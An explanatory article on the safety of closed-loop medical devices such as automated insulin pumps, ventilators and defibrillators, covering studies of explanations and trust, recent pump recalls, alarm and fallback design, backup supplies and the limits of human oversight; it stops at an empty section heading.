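Patients advise the FDA on medical devices through its Patient Engagement Advisory Committee. Robinson, Liday and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, used FDA funding to build on the committee's work. They held focus groups and interviews with 41 people with diabetes and interviewed six health professionals in Alaska, Idaho and Virginia, asking what people need to know to use devices with AI safely.

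Many of the answers concerned operational transparency. Patients wanted to understand alerts, some of which appeared only as codes, and to know immediately if the glucose sensor lost its connection to the pump. They wanted to notice an override or shutdown in time to respond. They also asked for a way to double-check readings.

Patients also wanted to know about testing, especially whether the people who had tried the device were like them in age, sex, ethnicity and type of diabetes. That question is sensible because average results may be a poor guide for a group that hardly took part. Most participants wanted to know more than their training had covered about what the device measured, why, and how it would use the results. These are requests for a general explanation, and few of the requests that Robinson and colleagues list are about how an algorithm arrives at a particular dose.

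Robinson's study asked participants about safe use, which invited practical answers, so it doesn't show that patients are uninterested in the algorithm. The participants may also have been unusually comfortable with devices, as 33 of the 41 counted as advanced technology users. Some Māori users of an open-source insulin system mistrusted it when they could not follow its decisions.

Patients found too much information at once overwhelming, and many did not know what to ask until they had used a device for some weeks. They suggested training in stages. The health professionals wanted few, clear alerts. Continuous readings already give people extra work. *Can Computing Systems Eventually Disappear?* (2026), a study of long-term users of diabetes technology, notes that these users have to interpret the data, respond to feedback and decide when an output needs a closer look.

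### Whether more information helps people predict the dose

The University of Lübeck's *DiaTrust* project aims to help people with type 1 diabetes reach an appropriate level of trust in automated insulin delivery. The project responds to a concern that patients used to managing their diabetes alone will keep overruling the system or switching it off. One of its ideas is to let people watch the system handle a difficult situation, or to help them better understand how it works.

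*How Do Users Experience Traceability of AI Systems?* (Schrills and Franke, 2023) reports an experiment that tested whether showing users more information improves their understanding. Eighty people with type 1 diabetes completed the experiment, and the analysis included 70 of them. *Integrating Humans and Artificial Intelligence in Diagnostic Tasks* (Schrills, 2025) gives the full methods and results.

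Participants looked at screens from a simulated insulin system that used machine learning. One group saw four pieces of information beside each dose: glucose, active insulin, carbohydrate in the body and current activity. A second group also saw four settings, such as the glucose target. A third group saw all of these plus four of the algorithm's estimates, including how much one unit of insulin would lower the person's glucose. Everyone studied 60 cases in four blocks and then tried to predict the system's output in 20 new ones.

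The third group took more than twice as long to make their predictions as the group with the least information, but did not predict significantly better. People who saw more information rated the system as more transparent, but only after 45 cases. They did not find it significantly more understandable or predictable.

Participants who felt they could follow the system also trusted it more, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.85 (1 would be a perfect correlation). But feeling able to follow the system had no significant correlation with predicting it well. A display that makes people feel they understand a device can therefore raise their trust without helping them predict what it will do.

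This does not settle whether better displays help users of real pumps. Each group had only 22 to 24 people, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Participants looked at still images of invented cases, and their answers did not affect their own insulin doses. The simulated algorithm explained only 38% of the variation in its test data, so knowing a lot about diabetes may not have helped much in predicting what it would do. A conventional controller's rules are probably easier to learn.

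The participants' comments suggest a better kind of display. One person with the fullest display asked how much of the insulin was for correcting glucose and how much was for food. Another wanted the screen to highlight whatever mattered most to the calculation at that moment. Both wanted the device to show its calculation in a way they could compare with their own, which is a much smaller request than seeing everything.

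Participants' ratings of the system fell after they had tried to predict what it would do. Schrills and Franke had expected ratings to rise, but they suggest that designers could ask people to make predictions to show them how well they understand a system. *Safe Environments to Understand Medical AI* (Schrills, Gruner and colleagues, 2023) describes a diabetes simulator designed for users of automated insulin delivery, where a wrong guess would do no harm.

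### Doctors given advice with and without explanations

Most experiments on explanations in medicine test software that advises a doctor. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) gave 86 intensive-care doctors short descriptions of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctors had to choose doses of fluid and a vasopressor for the next hour. Depending on the case, they saw the patient's data alone or with the doses other doctors had given similar patients, a dose suggested by an AI system, or the AI dose with an explanation.

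The AI system was trained on the records of 17,083 patients. Its suggestions changed doctors' fluid doses by an average of 90 mL an hour compared with the doses they chose from the patient's data alone. Adding an explanation did not increase the suggestions' influence. With one, the average change in fluid dose was 85 mL an hour, and the change in vasopressor dose was the same as without one.

Doctors who said the explanations were useful followed the explained advice no more closely than those who said they were not. Asking doctors whether an explanation helped is therefore a poor way to find out whether it changed what they did.

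The type of explanation may be part of the reason. The system sorts patients into 750 groups and suggests a dose for each group. The explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient was most typical of their group. This showed why the system had put the patient in that group, but not why the dose suited the group. Some doctors also said the listed measurements made no physiological sense. A better explanation might have had more influence, but that would be an improvement only if the advice was good. The study could not test whether it was, because these cases had no agreed right dose.

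Doctors can be quick to follow AI advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, by Nagendran and colleagues, physicians in a simulated intensive care unit changed their prescription in 105 of 228 trials after seeing an AI suggestion. Some of the suggestions were deliberately unsafe. The paper also cites a study of software for choosing psychiatric drugs, in which explanations did not protect clinicians from bad recommendations.

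*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors trust an AI system more when they can see its steps. Three physicians judged answers to 315 cases from sources such as medical exams and image quizzes. One version of OpenAI's o3 model could search the literature, use clinical calculators and analyse images, and the physicians could see each step. Another had its tools switched off and showed only its written reasoning.

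The physicians preferred the reasoning of the version with tools in 265 cases, or 84%. They then ranked its final answers against those of the other version and an older model, according to which they would be most willing to adopt. The version with tools was wrong in 205 cases, and the physicians still ranked 49 of those wrong answers first. Altogether they ranked it first 154 times, so

49 ÷ 154 ≈ 32%

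of the answers they were most ready to adopt from it were wrong.

The tools also made the model more accurate. It was right in about 35% of cases with them and about 22% without, so the physicians may have trusted its answers because they were better, rather than because the steps were visible. The physicians had to rank one of the three answers first in every case, so a first place means only that a physician preferred that answer to the other two, not that they would have acted on it. Another AI model judged which answers were correct, which adds some error. Still, seeing the steps clearly did not stop three trained physicians from favouring wrong answers.

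Nagendran's and Yan's experiments tested advice, not devices that act on their own. A doctor can check advice against the patient's condition and ignore it, but by the time someone with an insulin pump reads an explanation, the pump has usually already delivered the insulin. If explanations do little for a doctor who has time to consider them, there is even less reason to expect them to protect someone from a closed-loop device's next dose.

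### Whether a device must be explainable to be trusted

Clinicians, researchers and regulators often demand explainable AI, as Nagendran and colleagues note. The argument behind the demand goes roughly like this:

1. A patient who relies on a device can come to harm if it decides wrongly, so trust in it needs good reasons.
2. To have good reasons to trust a decision, someone must be able to check that it rests on sound grounds.
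3. Nobody can check those grounds without an explanation of how the device reached the decision.
4. So a device whose decisions nobody can explain does not deserve trust.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London rejects premise 2. Doctors often use treatments whose mechanism is unknown. They prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone understood how it worked, and it is still uncertain how lithium steadies mood. They had good reason to use both drugs because they could see that patients got better. London concludes that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, being able to explain a result can matter less than being able to produce it reliably and verify it.

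He was writing mainly about machine learning that diagnoses or predicts, but his reply is strongest for the routine doses of a closed-loop device. An insulin pump that recalculates every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. Nobody will check the reasoning behind each one, and a sleeping user cannot check any. Good results in similar patients and firm limits on the dose give that user better grounds for trust than an explanation on the screen. The doctors in Nagendran's study seem to have taken a similar view of advice. They rated the importance of evidence from randomised trials at 3.3 out of 5 and the usefulness of explanations at only about 2 out of 5. These ratings answered different questions, so they are not directly comparable.

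An explanation can also mislead. Nagendran and colleagues describe an experiment outside medicine in which people followed AI advice more when it came with an explanation, whether the explanation was good or poor. This is a problem for premise 3, because people who respond that way are not checking the grounds for the advice. The risk is greater with learned controllers because their explanations may only approximate a complicated calculation, while a conventional controller can show the calculation itself.

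The case for explanation is strongest where there is no direct evidence of how a device performs. One lithium tablet is much like the next, but a closed-loop device can behave differently after a change of settings, software or sensor. Someone then has to judge whether the old results still apply, which requires knowing how the device works.

FDA gives an example. Suppose a study tested a dosing table that nurses used once an hour, and a company builds the same table into a device that applies it more often. If the table says to add 5 mL an hour whenever pressure is low, hourly use adds 5 in the first hour. A device that applies it every five minutes adds

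12 × 5 = 60 mL per hour

over the same time, if pressure stays low. The study's good results say little about this device, and a reviewer who can read the rule will notice the problem before a patient is harmed. A reviewer who sees only the study's results will not.

London's examples also do not excuse secrecy. Nobody knew how lithium worked, so nobody was withholding an explanation. The makers of most closed-loop devices could explain their proprietary algorithms completely, so they cannot cite the limits of medical knowledge if they decline to do so.

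After an incident, investigators have to find out whether the sensor, the algorithm, the pump or the user caused the harm, or it may happen to someone else. FDA recommends that devices log the system's variables, changes of mode, adjustments and everything the user entered, so that investigators can trace the cause. The log has to include what went into the calculation as well as the dose. If it left out the insulin still active from earlier doses, for example, the dose in the first worked example would look like a fault, because an investigator would expect 1.4 units and see that the pump gave only 0.6.

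## What happens when the device fails

Investigators can spend months tracing a fault through a device's log. The patient has to respond while the fault is happening, often with nothing to go on except what the device shows or sounds. It therefore helps to sort failures by what the patient notices:

- the device stops treatment and raises an alarm
- it stops treatment because of a false alarm
- it keeps working but acts on a wrong measurement
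- it fails silently, which means that a fault harms the treatment without triggering any alarm

The same fault can have different consequences depending on whether the user notices the alarm. A blocked insulin tube that sets off an alarm at lunchtime is a nuisance, but if the user sleeps through the alarm, the blockage goes unnoticed, as it would with no alarm.

Most recent failures with good public records involve insulin pumps, which run conventional control algorithms. The fault was often outside the dosing rules, for example in a speaker, the tubing or the software that checks the pump for problems.

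### How a device hands back control

A fallback mode is the state a closed-loop device enters when it detects a fault and stops automatic control. For example, a controller might read a patient's blood pressure through a catheter in an artery and adjust a drug that raises the pressure. If a nurse draws blood through the same catheter while the pump is running at 30 mL an hour, the pressure reading drops sharply although the patient is fine.

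Until the controller detects that the reading is false, it will treat a collapse that has not happened. Under the simple rule described earlier, it will run the pump at its maximum of 60 mL an hour, twice the intended rate. Thirty seconds of that probably does little harm, but ten minutes could do a lot. But if the controller switches to manual control at the first odd reading, the nurse will have to run the infusion herself every time she takes a sample. FDA recommends that makers plan for both brief and lasting disturbances in the signal and, for some devices, monitor the sensor and the pump for faults.

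Next, the device needs a safe state to enter. Stopping the infusion could let the patient's pressure fall within minutes. Continuing at the latest rate is also risky, because the false reading may have set it to 60 mL an hour. A better fallback would be to return to the rate from before the signal failed, or switch to a second sensor such as an arm cuff. Other devices need other fallbacks. A ventilator has to keep delivering breaths at fixed settings, but an insulin pump with a blocked tube cannot continue at all.

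The alarm then has to reach someone who can act before the patient comes to harm. FDA counts any alert that is meant to control a risk as an alarm, and recommends that makers evaluate it as one. For a fallback that depends on a person, the requirement is

time to detect + time to notice + time to fix < time to harm

An insulin pump can detect a fault correctly and still leave its user in danger. Suppose, using invented figures, that the pump's tube blocks at bedtime. The pump is delivering 0.8 units an hour, and its alarm goes off only when 2 units have built up behind the blockage, which takes 2 ÷ 0.8 = 2.5 hours. The user sleeps through the alarm for four hours and then needs half an hour to change the tubing. That makes seven hours without insulin, longer than the four to six hours in which ketones can develop.

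When control passes from the device to the user, the user should be able to take over without obstruction. FDA recommends that manufacturers allow for the user's reaction time, training and access to the controls, and verify that users can do what the fallback requires. The agency also wants manufacturers who run clinical studies to record how people respond to real faults, because some errors in using automation only show up in realistic conditions.

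Returning to automatic control can go wrong too, even if the user has entered any treatment given in the meantime. If a loose connection caused the failure, a controller that resumes at the first good reading could switch in and out of automatic mode for hours. Requiring several good readings in a row would prevent most of that, but would make the wait slightly longer.

### When the part that raises the alarm breaks

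In 2025, Tandem Diabetes Care, the US maker of the pumps that run Control-IQ, warned that two of its models could stop delivering insulin because of problems with parts that don't touch it. The models were the t:slim X2, which has a touchscreen, and the smaller Mobi, which users control from a phone.

Tandem's Mobi insulin pump has a small motor that vibrates for alerts, and its software regularly checks the current through this motor. According to FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* (2025), some software versions could wrongly detect a motor fault. The pump then displays "Malfunction 12", stops delivering insulin and disconnects from the glucose sensor and the phone app. By 4 November 2025, Tandem had reported four serious injuries and no deaths. Fierce Biotech's *Tandem Diabetes issues software device correction for insulin pump malfunction* reports that more than 17,700 pumps were affected.

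FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* notice for the t:slim X2 explains that a wiring fault in the pump's speaker triggers "Malfunction 16", which stops insulin delivery and interrupts glucose readings. A copy of the agency's recall record in Recall Atlas' *Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump recall (Nov 2026)* (2026) adds that the fault prevents audible alerts. The pump could therefore stop delivering insulin without the user hearing an alert.

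Tandem advised t:slim X2 users to turn on notifications in its phone app. It told people with Dexcom sensors to use Dexcom's own app as a second source of glucose alarms. It also planned a software update to detect speaker failure earlier and add persistent vibration alerts.

It may seem perverse for a pump to stop insulin because its speaker has failed. The designers presumably reasoned that a pump without a working alarm could let a later blockage go unnoticed. But a blockage is only a possibility, while stopping the pump certainly interrupts treatment. Suppose blockages happen once in 1,000 days. If the pump kept running for another 12 hours while the user fetched a replacement, the chance of a blockage in that time would be

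0.5 ÷ 1,000 = 1 in 2,000

Based on that figure, it looks safer to keep delivering insulin and warn the user by phone or vibration. A wiring fault could spread to other parts and make continued delivery more dangerous, but that concern is much weaker for the Mobi, whose vibration motor may have been working properly.

A phone app can also cause a pump to fail. In 2024 Tandem recalled version 2.7 of its iPhone app for the t:slim X2 because a software problem could drain the pump's battery and shut the pump down. The FDA told users to have the pump at or near full charge before sleeping and to start charging at the first low-battery alert. A phone app is still a useful second source of alarms, but a user who depends on one also has to keep it working.

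All of these were Class I recalls, the FDA's most serious category, meaning that using the device may cause serious injury or death. Despite the term, patients often keep a recalled device and have it corrected, for example with new software. Tandem told users whose pumps had not malfunctioned to keep using them but to take precautions, because the fault could occur at any time.

### Alarms with no fault behind them

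In November 2026, the FDA announced a Class I recall of certain Tandem Mobi insulin pumps that can report a blockage when insulin is flowing normally. The pump then suspends insulin until the user acknowledges the alarm and resumes delivery. Tandem is removing some pumps and has sent new instructions to all other Mobi users. According to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026), a report based on the agency's notice, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths by 28 October 2026.

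When an insulin pump falsely detects a blockage, it sounds an alarm and stops delivery until the user resumes it. During the day, this may take the user a minute to deal with. At night, a user who silences the alarm half asleep and doesn't resume delivery gets no more insulin than if the blockage were real.

Even a very good detector will produce mostly false alarms if the fault is rare. Suppose that, over 100,000 days of use, pumps have one real blockage per 1,000 days, or 100 in all. The detector catches 99% of these. On each day without a blockage, there is a 0.5% chance of a false alarm. That gives 99 real alarms and about 500 false ones, so

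99 ÷ (99 + 500) ≈ 17%

of alarms are real, or about one in six. One user would get roughly two alarms a year and a real one about every three years. After several false alarms, many people would assume that the next is false as well, and one day they would be wrong. Frequent alarms also help drive some users to give up automation altogether.

A company could make the detector less sensitive. Suppose it then catches only 90% of blockages, but its false-alarm rate falls to 0.1% a day. Suppose also that users leave 5% of alarms, real or false, unanswered for hours, and that a missed blockage lasts for hours too.

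| Over 100,000 days | Sensitive setting | Less sensitive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Real blockages detected | 99 | 90 |
| Real blockages missed | 1 | 10 |
| False alarms | About 500 | About 100 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 17% | 47% |
| Interruptions that last for hours | About 31 | About 19 |

The less sensitive setting misses ten times as many blockages, but it less often leaves people without insulin for hours. This is because every alarm stops the pump, so each unanswered alarm interrupts their insulin. On these figures, the less sensitive setting is better only if users leave more than about 2% of alarms unanswered, for example by sleeping through them.

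The result also depends on what the pump does when it suspects a blockage. If it sounded the alarm but kept trying to deliver insulin, an unanswered false alarm would not disrupt treatment. But this might be unsafe in a real blockage, because insulin can build up behind it and enter the body all at once when the tube clears. A maker could still reduce the harm from false alarms by having a stopped pump retest the flow after a few minutes and restart by itself if it finds no blockage.

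### What a defibrillator trial found

Implanted defibrillators present the same choice with higher stakes. The device must determine within seconds whether a fast heartbeat is lethal. If it waits too long, the patient may die, but an unnecessary shock is painful and may be harmful. Doctors used to set these devices to react quickly.

The MADIT-RIT trial, which Moss and colleagues published in 2012, tested whether that was wise. Its 1,500 patients were at risk of a lethal rhythm but had not yet had one. Their defibrillators used fixed rules based on how fast the heart was beating and for how long, with no machine learning. The researchers randomly assigned each patient to one of three settings and followed them for an average of 1.4 years.

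| Setting | When the device treats | Patients with unneeded therapy | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | From 170 beats a minute, after 2.5 seconds or less | 20% | 6.6% |
| High-rate | From 200 beats a minute, after 2.5 seconds | 4% | 3.2% |
| Delayed | After 60 seconds at 170 to 199 beats, 12 seconds at 200 to 249, and 2.5 seconds above that | 5% | 4.3% |

The high-rate and delayed settings both cut unneeded therapy, meaning shocks or bursts of rapid pacing, by about three-quarters or more. Deaths fell by about half with the high-rate setting. They fell less with the delayed setting, and that drop could have been due to chance. Patients did not faint significantly more often; more fainting would have been an early sign that the devices were waiting too long to treat.

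One explanation is that many fast rhythms end by themselves if the device waits, and that treating them does some harm. The trial could not prove that this is why fewer people died, and the numbers of deaths were small (34, 16 and 21). It also tested only particular thresholds in particular patients, and a defibrillator that ignored everything below 250 beats a minute would miss deadly rhythms.

MADIT-RIT is relevant to other closed-loop devices because the quicker setting had seemed safer. Designers of alarms and fallbacks can easily make the same assumption, because people notice missed faults but rarely count the harm from false alarms. A trial of insulin pumps could compare alarm settings in the same way, measuring hours without insulin and hospital admissions.

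### Wrong doses from a pump that seems to work

A patient can notice that a pump has stopped. If the pump keeps running on a wrong measurement, however, the screen may look normal, as in the earlier case of a sensor that read 40 mg/dL too high. Software can also misrepresent a patient's glucose even when the sensor readings are correct.

In February 2025, Tandem found such a defect in version 7.9 of its pump software. It occurred when people used the software with Control-IQ+, a newer version of Control-IQ. The pump sometimes loses contact with the sensor and has to fill in the missing readings. FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) explains that the software got the glucose trend wrong if the reading at the start or end of the gap was above 255 mg/dL. The pump could then deliver too much or too little insulin.

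An invented example shows how much a wrong trend can matter. The sensor reads 270, loses contact for 15 minutes and comes back at 240. Glucose is therefore falling by 2 mg/dL a minute, and a forecast for 30 minutes ahead should be

240 − 30 × 2 = 180

Control-IQ gives an automatic correction only if its forecast is above 180, so it should give none. If the software wrongly treats glucose as steady, the forecast is 240. With a target of 110, no active insulin and one unit lowering glucose by 50, the pump would deliver

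0.6 × (240 − 110) ÷ 50 = 1.56 units

which would lower glucose by 78 mg/dL when it is already falling. Every reading on the screen would be correct.

Tandem phoned affected customers and told them to turn Control-IQ+ off. Their pumps then delivered insulin at preset rates, without automatic adjustments. People had to make the switch to this fallback because the pumps had not detected anything wrong and would have kept running Control-IQ+.

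A second Control-IQ+ defect appears only with the Dexcom G7 sensor. The pump may give an unexpected automatic correction dose, which could cause low blood sugar, according to AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0232-2026*, a copy of the agency's record. Since the pump cannot take the insulin back, a user who spots such a dose needs to check their glucose and be ready to eat sugar. FDA recommends that makers of closed-loop devices watch for changes in parts from other companies. It also warns that a sensor accurate enough to use on its own may not be accurate enough to control treatment.

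These defects complicate the usual advice to install updates promptly. The false motor fault affected versions 7.6 and 7.7 of the Mobi's software, and both dosing defects affected releases of version 7.9. A Mobi user who put off updating in early 2025 avoided the dosing defects but kept the false motor fault. Tandem's later version 7.9.0.2 corrects the motor fault and isn't among the versions listed as having the Dexcom defect. Updating is still usually the right choice once a company has confirmed a fault in the old version, but extra finger-prick tests are a good idea for the first few days on new software.

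Sensors can also read too low. In late 2025 the US company Abbott issued a correction for some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors, which could give falsely low readings over long periods. Suppose a sensor reads 40 mg/dL too low and feeds an algorithm that stops background insulin when it forecasts glucose below 70. The pump would stop insulin when the patient's true glucose was heading for about 110, which is the target. Low-glucose warnings would also prompt the user to eat sugar. Both responses would raise glucose, while the display kept showing less than the true value. A finger-prick test is the quickest way for the user to detect the error.

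People can also cause wrong doses, by accident or on purpose. FDA lists cybersecurity threats among the hazards that makers should address. The iLet, the self-tuning insulin pump, has a limited access mode that is supposed to keep other people, such as small children, from changing anything. Beudamed, which copies FDA records, describes a fault that let someone bypass this mode without hacking, by pressing icons on the status bar. They could then stop the insulin or announce a meal that the patient was not going to eat. For most patients this kind of flaw is probably less dangerous than a blocked tube, but it is a good reason to install security fixes and keep the pump and phone locked.

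### Leaks that no alarm reports

The Omnipod 5, from the US company Insulet, is an automated insulin pump that sticks to the skin and has no external tubing. In 2026 Insulet recalled certain lots because tubing inside the pump could tear and leak insulin into the device instead of the body. Daily Hornet's *Insulet Recalls Omnipod 5 Insulin Pumps After 18 Serious Injuries Reported* says that the injuries included cases of diabetic ketoacidosis and that there were no reported deaths.

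A leak from a torn tube may not set off an insulin pump's alarms, because blockage detectors typically sense resistance to flow, and a torn tube offers less resistance than an intact one. The pump then records the leaked insulin as delivered and counts it when calculating the next dose.

Suppose half of the insulin leaks away. The sensor reads 250, the target is 110 and the pump has recorded 2 units as still active. It calculates

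(250 − 110) ÷ 50 − 2 = 0.8 units

Only 1 unit of insulin is actually active, so the patient needs 1.8 more. The pump sends 0.8 units, but only 0.4 reach the body. The patient then has 1.4 active units, which lower glucose by 70, to 180 instead of 110.

When an automated insulin pump leaks, it can partly compensate by adding more insulin while glucose stays high, since some of it gets through. But this also hides the leak, because the user may see somewhat high readings for many hours and attribute them to a meal. High glucose despite unusually large amounts of insulin is a better clue. Pump users who see that pattern should suspect a delivery problem, check for ketones, replace the pod or tubing and take the next correction by injection. They should also treat the pump's count of active insulin with caution for several hours, because some of that insulin never reached the body.

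Users of other closed-loop devices can look for the same mismatch between dose and response. If a blood-pressure drug is running fast but pressure barely rises, staff should check whether the drug is leaking into the bed as well as whether the patient is bleeding.

### What injury reports can and cannot show

The count of 1,248 serious injuries is not enough to determine how dangerous the pump is. To calculate an injury rate, you would also need to know how many people used the affected pumps, for how long, and how many injuries went unreported.

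Reports per device can mislead even when the number of devices is public. Cardiovascular Business' *FDA announces Class I recall after insulin pump software causes 224 injuries* gives 85,863 devices for the 2024 recall of the phone app, or one report per 383 devices. The false motor fault in the Mobi led to four reports among more than 17,700 pumps, or about one per 4,400. The app's rate is more than ten times as high, but the rates aren't directly comparable as measures of danger because the app's counts injuries while the Mobi's counts only serious ones, and users had the faulty software for different lengths of time.

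The number of harms counted can depend greatly on how harm is defined. In its announcement about the t:slim X2 speaker, Tandem Diabetes Care (2025) listed 59 reported injuries but 700 confirmed adverse events for the same fault, a count that included any confirmed high blood sugar.

Injury reports do not prove what caused the injury. The article about the phone app has "causes 224 injuries" in its headline, but its text says only that FDA had received reports of 224. People with type 1 diabetes are sometimes hospitalized with ketoacidosis when their pump is working properly. Suppose 20,000 people use a pump and two in every 100 have ketoacidosis in a year for reasons unrelated to it. Some of those 400 people will also have had a malfunction in the same week, and news of a recall may prompt them to report the ketoacidosis. Other users never connect a bad night with the pump, so they report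 nothing.

Investigators can better judge whether a malfunction contributed to harm when they look at an individual case. If the log shows that an insulin pump stopped at midnight and glucose climbed steadily from one o'clock, and the patient reached hospital at nine, the malfunction very probably contributed to the emergency. Many similar reports also give a company and a regulator good reason to look for a common fault, even before anyone can calculate how often such failures occur.

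A recall's class reflects how serious the harm could be, not how many people are at risk. The Class I recall for the defect involving gaps in sensor data covered 85 Mobi pumps. RegDataLab's *Z-0232-2026* lists 122,958 pumps for the defect involving the Dexcom G7, but that recall was only Class II, which FDA uses when harm is likely to be temporary or serious harm is unlikely. For a patient, it matters more whether a recall covers their own pump and software.

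Official records can also come late. Tandem began the Dexcom recall on 5 August 2025, but it did not appear in FDA's enforcement report until 29 October, 12 weeks later. For the data gaps, customers got a phone call six weeks before FDA posted the recall. Patients should therefore register the device with its maker, keep their contact details up to date and read what the company sends.

### What to have ready

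Most of Tandem's recall notices tell users to be prepared with another way of taking insulin, and none of the faults left time to order one. An insulin pump user needs:

- insulin pens or syringes, with insulin that is in date and a written plan for using them
- spare tubing or pods, a charger and any batteries the system needs
- a finger-prick meter with test strips, and a way to test for ketones
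- sugar or glucose tablets in case of too much insulin

The written plan matters because a failed pump may no longer show its settings. At a background rate of 0.8 units an hour, a pump delivers 19.2 units a day in addition to meal doses. Someone who replaces only the meal doses will run short of insulin, and one injection of rapid-acting insulin will not last the night. A clinician should work out in advance how much background insulin to inject, how often, and how to allow for the pump's most recent doses. Users of a self-tuning pump like the iLet need extra help with this because they may never have set a background rate or a carbohydrate ratio themselves. Their plan also needs updating as the pump's doses change.

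A second app that shows the same sensor's readings is useful if the pump's speaker fails, but the user needs a finger-prick meter to catch a sensor error. The user should test with the meter whenever the sensor reading does not fit how they feel, after any unexplained dose, and regularly while the pump is not working.

Practising before anything goes wrong is worthwhile. A user could spend a planned day on injections with advice from their clinic, or at least check that a partner knows where the pens are and how to respond to an alarm at night. Instructions can also contain mistakes. Recall Atlas lists a 2026 recall of Tandem's Czech user guide, whose most significant error was wrongly telling users to verify that the infusion set was connected to the body. A nurse demonstrating the steps would probably have caught the mistake.

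Other devices call for different backups. Someone at home who cannot breathe without a ventilator needs backup power and either a second ventilator or another immediate way of getting breaths, such as a hand-squeezed bag. They also need a person in the house who can use this equipment. Operating theatre staff need to be able to run the drug pump by hand and check blood pressure with an arm cuff. A patient with a brain stimulator should know how to return it to constant stimulation and whom to call if symptoms worsen quickly.

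An implanted defibrillator has no backup that the patient can operate, because the patient will be unconscious when one is needed. People around the patient need to know how to call an ambulance, start chest compressions and use a public defibrillator if one is nearby.

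## What human oversight can and cannot catch

Saying that a person is in charge of a closed-loop device means little without saying what that person can do. A nurse can take over from a ventilator, and someone with an insulin pump can eat sugar if the pump has given too much insulin. But an implanted defibrillator automatically determines whether to deliver a shock, often when the patient is already unconscious.

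Human oversight is a person's ability to notice, understand and correct what a device does in time. It can take four forms:

- approving each action before the device carries it out
- supervising the device while it works, with the power to stop it
- setting limits beforehand on what it may do
- reviewing afterwards what it did

A closed-loop device acts without waiting for approval, and requiring approval for every change would make it of little use. A ventilator that gives 20 breaths a minute gives 28,800 a day, and may adjust any of them. A hospital could still require approval during a trial period. Zabolotnii and colleagues propose that AI tools in medicine should first only raise alerts, then make recommendations, and act directly only after there is good evidence that they are safe. Their proposal covers tools built on language models, but a blood-pressure controller could also spend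 a few weeks suggesting infusion rates for a nurse to approve. Staff would learn how often they disagreed with the controller, but not how it behaves when it acts on its own every few seconds.

Limits work even when nobody is monitoring the device. Reviews come too late to help the people already affected by a fault, but they can reveal patterns that are invisible at the time. If a pump fault occurs on one night in 100, a single user may not recognise it for months, but a clinic reviewing the records of 200 users has about 60 such nights to examine every month.

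### What staff do when a ventilator adjusts itself

INTELLiVENT-ASV, the closed-loop ventilator mode described earlier, relies on every form of oversight except approval. It uses conventional formulas and rules, not machine learning. *Effect of Automated Closed-loop ventilation versus convenTional VEntilation on duration and quality* (Botta, Tsonas and colleagues, 2022) describes how staff set it up. Before the mode takes over, they enter the patient's sex and measured height, attach sensors for blood oxygen and exhaled carbon dioxide, and choose target ranges and alarm limits. If the patient has a brain injury, long-standing high carbon dioxide or ARDS (a severe inflammation of the lungs), they also select that condition.

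The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE*, a critical appraisal of the main trial, gives the usual targets as an oxygen saturation of 92% to 96% and exhaled carbon dioxide of 35 to 45 mmHg. For patients with a brain injury, the oxygen target rises to 95% to 99% and the carbon dioxide target stays close to 35 mmHg. To meet these targets, the ventilator chooses the combination of breath size and breathing rate that takes the least effort. When the patient starts breathing, it can gradually reduce support, test for about half an hour whether the patient can breathe alone, and restore support if the patient cannot.

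Selecting the patient's condition is an important part of oversight. If a doctor forgets to select "brain injury", the ventilator will accurately adjust breathing support to meet the wrong targets, and no alarm will sound because every reading is in range.

Staff also have information that the ventilator lacks. Botta and colleagues tell them to adjust the targets once they have the first blood sample from an artery. Suppose the exhaled carbon dioxide is 40 mmHg but the blood sample shows 52, a gap of 12. If the doctor wants about 45 in the blood, the exhaled target should be about

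45 − 12 = 33 mmHg

The ventilator cannot discover this gap from its own sensors.

### Four conditions for a useful overseer

The claim that a human in charge makes a device safe rests on four premises:

1. When the device goes wrong, the person notices.
2. The person understands what is wrong.
3. The person knows better than the device what to do.
4. The person can act before the patient comes to harm.

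Oversight corrects a fault only if all four hold. Suppose that each holds nine times in ten, given that the ones before it held. The person then corrects

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 66%

of faults, and about a third get through. A perfect alarm would make the first premise certain, but the person would still correct only 73%. These figures are invented, and they leave out the harm people do by intervening when the device was right, as some insulin users did.

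### How much time there is

The time limit for responding to an alarm, described earlier, applies to all oversight and also has to include the time a person needs to work out what is wrong.

For a ventilator, the time to harm depends on how much oxygen the patient has in reserve. Benumof, Dagg and Benumof (1997), in *Critical Hemoglobin Desaturation Will Occur Before Return to an Unparalyzed State*, calculated how long it takes for oxygen saturation to fall to 80% after breathing stops. A healthy adult who starts with lungs full of oxygen takes nearly nine minutes, and a moderately ill one takes about five and a half. A patient in intensive care who has been breathing 40% oxygen has much less time.

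Suppose a breathing tube comes loose. The alarm sounds after 15 seconds, a nurse reaches the bed a minute later, finds the cause in 30 seconds and reconnects the tube in another 15, for a total of two minutes. If she is helping another patient and takes four minutes to arrive, the total is five minutes, which is probably too late for many patients in intensive care. A hospital that assigns more patients to each nurse because the ventilators adjust themselves makes the longer delay more likely.

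| Device | Time to harm | Who can step in | Oversight that can work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implanted defibrillator | Minutes once a lethal rhythm starts | Bystanders, if the device fails to act | Limits beforehand, review afterwards |
| Ventilator, if breathing support stops | Minutes | Staff close to the bed | Limits, supervision and review |
| Insulin pump, if insulin stops | About four to six hours for ketones to develop | The user or a relative, if awake | Limits, supervision and review |

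The American Heart Association has long estimated that the chance of surviving cardiac arrest falls by 7% to 10% with every minute without chest compressions or a shock. A defibrillator may act within 2.5 seconds of detecting a fast rhythm, too quickly for anyone to prevent an unnecessary shock. A cardiologist oversees the device by choosing its settings and reading its records.

An insulin user has less time to respond if the pump gives too much insulin than if it stops, and either problem can develop while the user sleeps.

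### What supervising a reliable machine does to people

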